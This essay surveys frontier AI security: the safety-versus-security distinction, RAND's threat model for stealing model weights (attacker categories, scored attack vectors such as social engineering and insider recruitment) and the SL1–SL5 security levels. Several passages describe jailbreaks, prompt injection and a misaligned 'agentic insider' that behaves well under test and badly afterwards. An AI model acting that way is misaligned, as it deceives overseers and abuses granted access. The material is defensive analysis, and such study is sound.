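# Security research on frontier AI: protecting models from theft and limiting their use in cyberattacks

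## What AI security covers and how it differs from alignment

AI security is the study of what a hostile person, company or state could do to an AI system, or with one, and how to stop them. Much of the current work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Alignment research, a neighbouring field, examines whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. Alignment is one part of AI safety, which covers harmful failures of AI systems more generally. People in these fields disagree about what each one covers. The disagreement matters because funders and regulators use these terms to divide up their work, and a danger that falls between two of them may get nobody's attention.

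### What there is to protect

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by having the model predict what comes next in a vast amount of text and adjusting them slightly to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Training takes enormous computing power, but the result is a file. Anyone who copies the file gets the product of the training without paying for it and needs only enough chips to run the model.

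Running a finished model is called inference. The computer combines the user's text with the weights to calculate a reply. Customers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally have no access to the weights. They use the model through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can therefore log requests, block some of them and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy running on somebody else's machines. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, give up this control on purpose.

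Security engineers traditionally aim for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. Integrity means that nobody tampers with the data or makes the system depart from its intended function. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that all three carry over to AI, though the attacks are unfamiliar to people used to ordinary software. Models memorise parts of their training data, so an attacker can sometimes extract private records from a chatbot word for word. Integrity fails when an attacker poisons the training data, words a request so that the model drops its refusals (a jailbreak), or plants instructions in text that the model will later read (prompt injection). Attackers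 can reduce availability by flooding a service with junk requests, and researchers have built "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use as much energy and time as possible.

### Accidents and adversaries

People usually distinguish security from safety by whether someone intended the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange messages. Noise on the line may garble a message. Alice can guard against that by sending a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes; a mismatch means an error. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match. Alice instead needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

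An intelligent opponent also makes average failure rates a poor guide to risk. A fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses may be tolerable, but Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the trigger can produce it every time. If L(θ, x) is the loss that a model with weights θ causes in situation x, safety engineers can often look for the θ that minimises the expected value of L over the situations they think the model will meet. Security engineers have to assume that the opponent picks the situation, so they look for the θ that minimises the maximum of L over every x the opponent could choose. A single successful attack can therefore discredit a defence, while a safety measure can remain acceptable despite occasional accidents.

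A second way to distinguish safety from security ignores intent. *Not All Anquan Is the Same (2026)*, a proposal about Chinese technical vocabulary, takes it from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Under their definition, safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. Both this test and the one based on intent class a self-driving car that misreads a wet road as a safety problem and a burgled server as a security problem. The two tests give different answers for some of the cases that frontier developers worry about most.

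### Three cases

If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's weights, that is a security failure by either test, but it also matters to alignment researchers. Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) explained why in *The AI Security Landscape* (2025), a talk with Sella Nevo of the American research institute RAND. Anyone who obtains the system can fairly easily remove many of its safety measures, Lahav said, so a developer could solve alignment and lose the benefit in a single break-in. He summarised this as "you can't be safe if you're not secure". That seems right for theft, but a secure model isn't necessarily safe, because a developer can perfectly guard a badly aligned one.

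Suppose a criminal with a paid account asks a model to write malware. This is a security matter if we classify it by intent, because the criminal means harm, but a safety matter if we classify it by the direction of harm, because the damage falls on the outside world rather than on the model. If the criminal asks plainly and the model complies, nobody has broken into anything, and the fault lies in how the developer trained the model or in what the developer chose to allow. If the model refuses and the criminal gets around the refusal with a jailbreak, the integrity of a guardrail has failed.

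Qi and colleagues use this point to clarify an old dispute about jailbreaks. A security researcher can still count a jailbreak as a failure when its output is useless, because the guardrail did not hold as intended and will need to hold once models know more. Critics had argued that the attacks hardly mattered because the bomb-making instructions people coaxed out of early chatbots were naive and impractical.

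The last case is a model that acts against its operator. This mostly concerns agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line or an email account to carry out long tasks by themselves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents (2026)* uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that works against human intentions, without any outside attacker, because training gave it a subtly wrong goal. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the US government's definition of insider risk as the misuse of authorised access.

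This case belongs to both fields. The cause is an alignment failure, but many of the remedies are measures security departments already apply to staff, such as narrow permissions, logs, and monitoring. A bank can limit what a dishonest clerk steals without knowing why the clerk turned dishonest. AI agents differ from staff in some ways, however. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent has broad access like an employee but can act at the scale of an outside attacker, which could overwhelm checks that depend on human labour. But an agent cannot follow someone through a locked door or plug in a USB stick.

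The agent survey goes further and claims that no test before deployment can detect such an insider. This is true only because the survey defines an insider as an agent that behaves well under test and badly afterwards. The claim leaves open how many misaligned models would manage to do this. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* instead excludes this case from security, which it limits to malicious actors "other than the model itself". That limit may suit a mathematical treatment, but it is awkward for a security team now that models under test have broken into outside systems.

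### How the term widened

A decade ago, "AI security" mostly meant adversarial machine learning. In the classic experiment, a researcher changes an image's pixels very slightly so that a program labels it incorrectly. Other researchers corrupted training data or proposed defences that others soon broke. Gekker and colleagues describe this work as foundational but tied to its time, when a model was one component of a larger system and did a single narrow job, such as fraud detection. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, general-purpose language models no longer fit that description.

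The meaning of "safety" was also shifting. According to Lin and colleagues, AI safety developed from the mid-2000s around hypothetical machines of superhuman intelligence. An influential 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", focused on accidents in machine learning and treated security as a closely related but separate field. By 2025 the International AI Safety Report counted malicious use as a safety risk. The British government, by contrast, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The Center for AI Policy remarked in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that all of these harms have a clear perpetrator, and that bias and freedom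 of speech were no longer in scope.

In a talk that same month, Lahav and Sella Nevo proposed treating AI security, which Lahav described as a very young field, as the whole intersection of AI and security. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), which both men helped write, uses a similarly broad definition. It covers the protection of weights and other assets, tests of whether models make cyberattacks easier, security standards, AI tools for defenders, and the use of information-security methods to contain AI agents that may be malicious. It excludes most of AI's role in national security strategy.

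This broad definition covers both the malware case and the disloyal agent, but it also makes the label less informative. A government could spend heavily on "AI security" by guarding model weights against spies, yet do nothing to protect a hospital whose chatbot obeys instructions hidden in an email.

### What the experts put first

Gekker and colleagues studied which projects in this field should get money and effort first. Of the 30 people they invited to scoping interviews, five took part. The team drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. Then, at a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government, three from civil society) added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work. The final list had 68 projects.

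The authors converted the importance scores from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide, and then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth can expect credit for a quarter of the result.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
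|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government threat intelligence for AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (staged attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

A deterrence strategy ranked first for importance. Under it, the US government would commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. The resource hub, a curated collection of tools and guidance, ranked first for cost-effectiveness because it is cheap and has few rivals, even though it has the lowest importance score of any project in either top ten. Its ranking is a reason to build one soon, but doesn't suggest that it matters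 more than deterrence.

The order at the top of the importance list deserves little weight. On the converted scale, a 5 is worth 90 points more than a 4. If all 14 participants scored a project and one changed a 4 to a 5, the average would rise by about 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14), which is more than the gap between first place and fifth. The authors warn that small panels and stretched scores can exaggerate extreme ratings, and that recruiting through professional networks may have skewed the sample.

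Three of the paper's authors, Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded it and hold equity. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications had the second and third highest cost-effectiveness scores, although the published top ten, which merged and rebalanced some entries, omits auditing. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, whose monitoring tools for agents fit several of the recommendations. The paper discloses these ties, and RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure before they judged the paper. Workshop participants supplied the importance scores, which lessens the concern about bias, but Irregular's researchers helped design the process. The ranking is probably best read as the considered opinion of a small, well-informed group, some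 of whom have a financial interest in its acceptance.

### The dispute over the boundary

The ninth item on the cost-effectiveness list is a request for clearer vocabulary. Gekker and colleagues warn against standardising terms too early, because some disputes over terms reflect disagreements about substance.

Lin and colleagues argue that the terms should be kept separate and distinguished by intent. Others have adopted their definitions, including the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI (2026)*. Their best argument is that the methods differ. In cybersecurity, for example, "red-teaming" means a realistic staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds, while AI developers often use the word for probing what harmful things a model might produce. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems (2026)* warns that borrowing a term without its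 rigour can give people a false sense of assurance.

Qi and colleagues suggest that safety and security also carry different duties under US law. A company that built no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes, while one that followed best practice might escape liability if users broke through its guardrails, though the law is unsettled. The distinction also matters in diplomacy. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), and American officials found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques than security ones, because sharing the latter could expose weaknesses in their own systems.

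Qi and colleagues accept the distinction but want one risk management process that explicitly includes both sets of aims. They fear that a process will miss whatever it does not name. US rules already required medical device makers to manage risk, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate guidance to get them to consider cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and that none of those five uses refers to attacks on the model. A joint process also lets one decision-maker weigh the trade-offs. Training a model on hostile inputs makes it harder to fool but often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a team responsible only for defending against attacks has little reason to care about that loss. Lin and colleagues also end by calling for unified risk management,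 so the two papers differ less than their titles suggest.

Others put one field inside the other. Qi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and co-authors, who file many security problems under safety, and Thacker, who makes safety a part of security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems (2025)* treats safety as the overall aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes and security as the narrower job of protecting the system from adversaries. Harm to people is a large part of why anyone guards a model, which supports putting security under safety. But a rival who steals weights to save on research costs does commercial damage even if no one gets hurt, and that loss fits badly under safety. If safety is instead made a part of security, harms without a perpetrator tend to be overlooked, as bias was in London.

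For some purposes, it makes no difference whether a failure is labeled a security problem. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety (2026)*, a study of rules for AI agents, gives the example of a shop whose agent must get approval for refunds above $50. The agent might break this rule because a fraudster tricks it or because it makes a mistake, but the programmer writes the same rule either way. Testers, however, need to know which danger they are testing for, because ordinary customers will reveal the mistakes, but finding the tricks requires someone who is trying to cheat.

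## Who would steal a model, and by what routes

A thief could target a frontier AI developer's model weights, training data, source code or researchers' know-how. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., RAND, 2024) gives priority to the weights and examines who might try to steal them and how.

### Why the weights come first

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids paying for the chips, data and research used to produce them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief then needs only chips and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

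Running a model is cheap by comparison. In 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. A thousand tokens is about 750 words. (RAND converts the price to $0.0065 per word, but it must mean per thousand words.) At half a cent per thousand tokens, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens.

A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The developer may never notice the theft, because the original stays in place. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which draws on an interview with Nevo and Lahav, adds that criminals could steal the weights of a fraud-detection model to study how it spots fraud and learn to get past it.

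RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to guard than the alternatives. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file. Many more staff need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Developers often scrape training data from public sources anyway.

A model's weights aren't always the most valuable thing to steal. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace holds, a rival could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the original computing power. A stolen training method, however, can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.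 A criminal gang would therefore probably prefer the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the method.

A thief can also steal a model from a partner that holds its weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, which still left two companies a thief could target.

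RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on Meta's LLaMA, from March 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. This count is a poor guide to how often theft happens, because it would not include a spy who kept the weights secret.

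### Five sizes of attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six were government security specialists, six were from the security industry and two were experts on insider threats. With their help, RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", or OC. The definition of each category sets a rough upper limit on that capacity.

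| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; for an insider, access |
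| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from varied professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

The categories describe operations rather than attackers. A crude attack sent unchanged to everyone counts as OC1, even if an experienced hacker sends it. The leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

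The budgets look small for governments because they cover only the operation itself, and the state has already built its tools and will use them again. In OC4, $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would cover little more than salaries in many countries. RAND warns that people who price an attack from scratch will underestimate how readily a state would carry it out.

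### Thirty-eight routes

RAND defines an attack vector as one technique that helps an attacker reach a model's weights or get them out. Its study lists 38 in nine categories. RAND included a technique if it found a real case of it working, several experts vouched for secret cases, or most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Most of the real cases come from outside AI.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
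|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An attacker got into Uber in 2022 by deceiving staff, and got past its second login check the same way |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for websites' identities, and issued fake certificates |
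| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A thief stole a laptop on which a US Veterans Affairs employee kept copies of 17.5 million people's records |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | An attacker worded requests to MathGPT, which turned maths questions into code, so that it exposed private system settings |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | The CIA picked up signals from an Egyptian embassy's cipher machine with microphones in the office below |
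| Physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, whose cipher machines dozens of countries used |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who worked in US intelligence and opposed American policy in Central America |

Some of these routes are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. One criminal service that sends deceptive emails and defeats common two-step logins rents for $400 a month. Zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million.

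Recruiting an employee is also less risky than people tend to assume, because the recruiter can pretend to be anyone and fit the story to the employee's beliefs, rather than offering money as a foreign agent and hoping the employee won't report it. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI progress should slow down. The recruiter could invent a scheme that supposedly achieves this, and the employee might hand over files to a hostile state while believing they were helping a good cause.

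### What the scores mean

RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Single zero-days, discovered or bought | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
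| A large, ready supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if several more steps remain. Running code on a random office laptop that offers no path to the weights doesn't count. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere. For attack vectors that involve beating a particular defence, the experts assumed the victim had that defence.

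The attacker must also be willing to use a given route. RAND notes that an army could seize a data centre without too much difficulty, yet it scores military takeover only 2 for OC5, presumably because of the cost and the likely retaliation.

The number of vectors that score 4 or 5 gives a rough idea of how the danger grows: none for OC1, two for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. Much of the increase therefore comes before any government gets involved. Nine vectors score 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text gives eight, but its table has nine). Six of these involve breaking into buildings or hardware, placing an agent on the staff, or gaining leverage over the company, which a security team focused mainly on software could easily overlook.

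Each score is for a single operation against a single target. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success, which earns it a 1, and attackers try it 20 times independently. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

RAND calls a vector with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", which is fair for one attempt but not for 20. The score is also very coarse at this end, since an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt and one with a 20% chance both get a 1. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 18% for the first attack and about 99% for the second. This matters because RAND uses a score above 1 to decide whether a given level of defence needs to cover a vector.

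Real attempts are rarely independent. If the first fails because the flaw isn't there, the next 19 will probably fail for the same reason. But attackers can also learn from a failure or move on to another company.

### From a first foothold to the weights

Real attackers typically combine several vectors, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The people who broke into LastPass, a password-storage company, began with an employee's home computer. They exploited a flaw in a media program, although a patch had been available for more than two years. They then installed software that recorded the employee's typing, and used a password it captured to reach sensitive company material.

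A theft of weights could follow the same pattern. The thief gets an employee's password, enters the internal network and looks for an administrator's credentials. Or the thief finds an unguarded copy of the weights, such as a checkpoint left over from training or a duplicate that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. The thief then has to move a very large file out of the network without being stopped.

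If the developer makes everyone update their home computers, the thief can send a deceptive email instead. If the developer issues physical security keys that defeat such emails, the thief can go through a contractor. The people who stole customer data from the retailer Target did this by first breaking into its heating and ventilation supplier.

Suppose a thief must pass three stages (getting in, gaining access to the weights and getting them out) and has three independent routes through each, every one with a 50% chance of working. The chance of passing one stage is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance of passing all three is about 67%. If the developer closes one route, the thief's chance of success falls only to about 57%. If the developer instead cuts all three routes at a single stage to 10% each, it falls to about 21%. It is therefore worth finding a stage that every thief must pass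 and defending every route through it. A forgotten copy of the weights is dangerous because it may let the thief avoid that stage.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking (running code, stealing credentials, and undermining or bypassing access controls). They disagreed far more about physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence and access to isolated networks. They also agreed more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5 attackers, which may be because few people outside intelligence agencies have seen OC4 and OC5 operations.

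Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's sound, power use, radio emissions or timing, were especially contentious. Many experts think extracting terabytes of weights this way is infeasible. But an attacker may only need the key that decrypts the weights, and researchers using $3,000 of equipment have extracted decryption keys from outside the room.

The experts also disagreed about access to large numbers of zero-days. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different kind of threat from one with two, because 50 are enough to get through several layers of defence and the monitoring software. It expects the Chinese government to have such a supply, since Chinese law requires people who find these flaws to report them to the state.

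Most experts agreed that there was large uncertainty about AI-specific attacks. Their views on model extraction, or recovering weights from a model's answers, ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The scores in the table, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, look like moderate estimates but are averages of these opposing views.

The experts agreed most clearly about insiders, whom they generally saw as a significant source of risk that deserved significant effort. Many insiders do harm without meaning to, for example by leaving a password in a public code repository.

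### How far to trust the framework

RAND puts every attacker on one scale and groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. The score for each vector reflects whichever type of attacker in the category is best at it, so the OC3 column describes someone with a professional gang's ability to find zero-days and a senior researcher's access. Such an attacker could exist if a gang bribed a researcher, but a company worried only about gangs would overestimate the threat by using this column.

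Each category is also supposed to include all the capacities of the ones below it, but a foreign intelligence agency does not start with an employee's access. It has to recruit someone or get someone hired, and RAND gives an OC4 operation only a 3 for getting someone hired. The scale assumes a foreign state acting secretly, and RAND says that developers will find it much harder to protect their models if their own government is willing to use its powers against them.

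The scores are based on expert judgement. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or general remarks rather than numbers, so RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion. RAND overrode claims that an attack was infeasible when real cases contradicted them. More than half of the interviewees had worked at AI companies, while only six came from national security bodies, whose staff are probably the best placed to judge OC4 and OC5.

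Relying on publicly known attacks biases the evidence in two directions. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an outsider would underestimate states. But the published examples are hundreds of successful break-ins, and nobody has counted the failures, so we know that these routes can work but not how often they do. A frontier developer is also likely to be better protected than the average company in the scoring exercise, so a 4 doesn't mean that a gang has a 60–80% chance against OpenAI. I trust the order of the scores more than the percentages.

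### When AI lends skill to weaker attackers

The scores are from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password cracking. It suspected that targeted deception would be among the first attacks to benefit from AI, because language models were already automating it.

If an amateur with $1,000 could use a model that finds software flaws as well as ten professionals do, RAND's definitions would class the amateur as OC3, because they compare what an operation can do with what a team of a given size could do. But the category would no longer indicate who the attacker is likely to be. A company that felt safe from organised crime because it had nothing a gang would want to steal might then face OC3 attacks from teenagers acting out of boredom.

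The number of attacks would also matter. In the score table, the amateur's chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day would rise from at most 20% to between 60% and 80%. Amateurs far outnumber syndicates, and a model that carries out most of an attack lets each of them try more often. Even if AI only slightly improved the odds of a single attempt, the chance that somebody eventually succeeds could rise a lot.

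AI would help attackers more with some routes than others. A model can write a convincing email, but it can't give an amateur legal cover, a tap on a telephone network or an agent who has worked at the company for years. An attacker using AI might then have OC3 skills in software and OC1 abilities in everything else, a combination that a single scale can't represent. Developers should estimate each group of vectors separately, and revise the software scores whenever tests show that models have become better at hacking. The scores won't necessarily all go up, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

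## The five security levels and where developers stand

RAND matched each of its five categories of attack with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attacks up to OC3, the category that includes criminal gangs and insiders. RAND also wrote a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum measures a developer would probably need. Because the levels are defined by the attacks a system can stop, a company could take every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its model weights to a gang, or keep the gang out with measures that aren't on the list.

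The security levels are this specific because regulators need a way to compare developers when a stolen model could harm the public, and security teams working separately can reach very different ideas of what counts as secure. Many security frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), let each organisation decide what it needs, which works well enough when a company mainly risks its own money. Developers had already published voluntary policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND found that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans.

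### What each level adds

Each benchmark includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | No number given |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2) | No number given |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 4 |
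| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | 8 |

SL1 is mostly what a company gets by renting computers from a big cloud provider and following ordinary security advice. Staff log in with a password and a second check, and each account has only the permissions its owner needs. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. These measures stop only the least capable attackers.

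At SL2, the company does the basics thoroughly. It keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks every copy, pays outsiders who report flaws and brings in external reviewers. The main danger is neglecting one area, such as filtering email poorly despite having strict password rules. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at this level.

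At SL3, the developer assumes that an attacker already works for the company, has an employee's stolen login or knows of a flaw that nobody else has found. It therefore reduces the attack surface, meaning the code, connections and people an attacker could exploit. It gives few people access to the weights, makes them work through interfaces that resist copying and runs a programme to detect insider threats. It also sets up honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when someone touches them. It pays an elite outside team to attack the company and gives that team access to its designs and code. It scrutinises its suppliers as well, including the makers of its air conditioners.

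A developer aiming for SL4 stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights. It stores the weights in isolation, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and adopts confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and hidden from whoever operates the machine. The developer also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

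At SL5, weights that aren't serving users sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source, and the company gives executives and key staff personal protection. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault that has stopped production.

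RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the four lower levels. It says a system at any of those levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The number of layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again to SL5 because state attackers may have a large stock of zero-days, each of which could open a layer. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any single layer. If the layers are independent, the attacker gets through two of them 25% of the time, four about 6% of the time and eight about 0.4% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that a single weakness, such as one administrator's account that controls everything, opens all eight at once, the attacker's chance rises to about 2.4%, and no number of extra layers can bring it below 2%. When a company buys eight products but manages them all from one login, the layers are not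 independent, and the protection is much closer to that of a single layer.

### Who may read the weights

The levels are easier to compare if we follow a single control through all five, such as limits on who can open the weights file.

At SL1, the company restricts access to sensitive files, keeps a log and encrypts the weights as best it can, but many people could still have access. At SL2, those people must prove their identity with a physical security key, and the company logs every sensitive action. A dishonest employee with access could still copy the weights, although the log might show who did it.

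Most researchers never need the file that holds a model's weights, so at SL3 the developer gives them a software interface that lets them run, adjust or study the model but makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Staff review activity both by hand and with automated tools, and employees know they are being monitored.

At SL4, specialised hardware guards every external connection to the weights, so it still limits what an employee can do after taking over the interface software. The developer's own testers also try to steal the weights, by hand and with automated tools. At SL5, nobody has unsupervised access, and the rules on moving data would stop even an approved person from taking large amounts out of the room. The company also bans any back-up route to the encryption keys, so it can't recover a key it loses.

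The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company aggressively cuts the list of authorised people, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease much of this disagreement. That seems right, because 200 researchers who can only send prompts and read answers are probably less dangerous than 20 who can copy the weights. The number of people with access is therefore a poor measure of risk unless we also know what each person can do.

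### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force has since tried to work out what would make it possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1, developed with security engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists.

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but isn't asking them to operate at that level now. Thiergart and colleagues therefore cover only the measures that take years to prepare. A company can't quickly rebuild a data centre whose walls leak radio signals. Chip makers have to include security features in a design before they send it for manufacture, so a developer that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to get those features added.

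The date also depends on a forecast of when AI research will be automated. The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. Models that can build better models would be an especially attractive target for a foreign state. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after automated research does. If automation takes longer, developers will have more time, but the construction and chip design will take just as long.

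The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use, so engineers who know the catalogue can see at once what is new. The catalogue leaves some details for each organisation to specify. For instance, one control requires two people to approve certain actions and lets the organisation choose which ones. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations involving protected models and their encryption keys, and add that one approver of any operation on weights must come from the most trusted tier of staff.

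#### Enclaves

The proposed network has no connection to the internet, although it can link several sites. It contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the protected models and every system that must access their weights, including those for training the models, running them and studying their internal workings. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, so a researcher can't open a coding session there to try out an idea.

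Experiments run outside the enclaves, on machines with limited privileges in the wider network. A protected model could still write the code for an experiment from inside an enclave. This arrangement is meant to let researchers keep trying things quickly without putting untested code next to the weights.

Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Transfers above that limit have to travel on encrypted physical media. This is a serious problem for developers who want to train one model across several data centres, because the machines at each site must keep exchanging updates. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest, as one option, carrying the updates between sites once a day.

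#### Buildings and staff

The building rules come from US standards for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. Sensitive areas have no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a chamber with two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. They can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks holding protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of a radio signal by a factor of ten billion.

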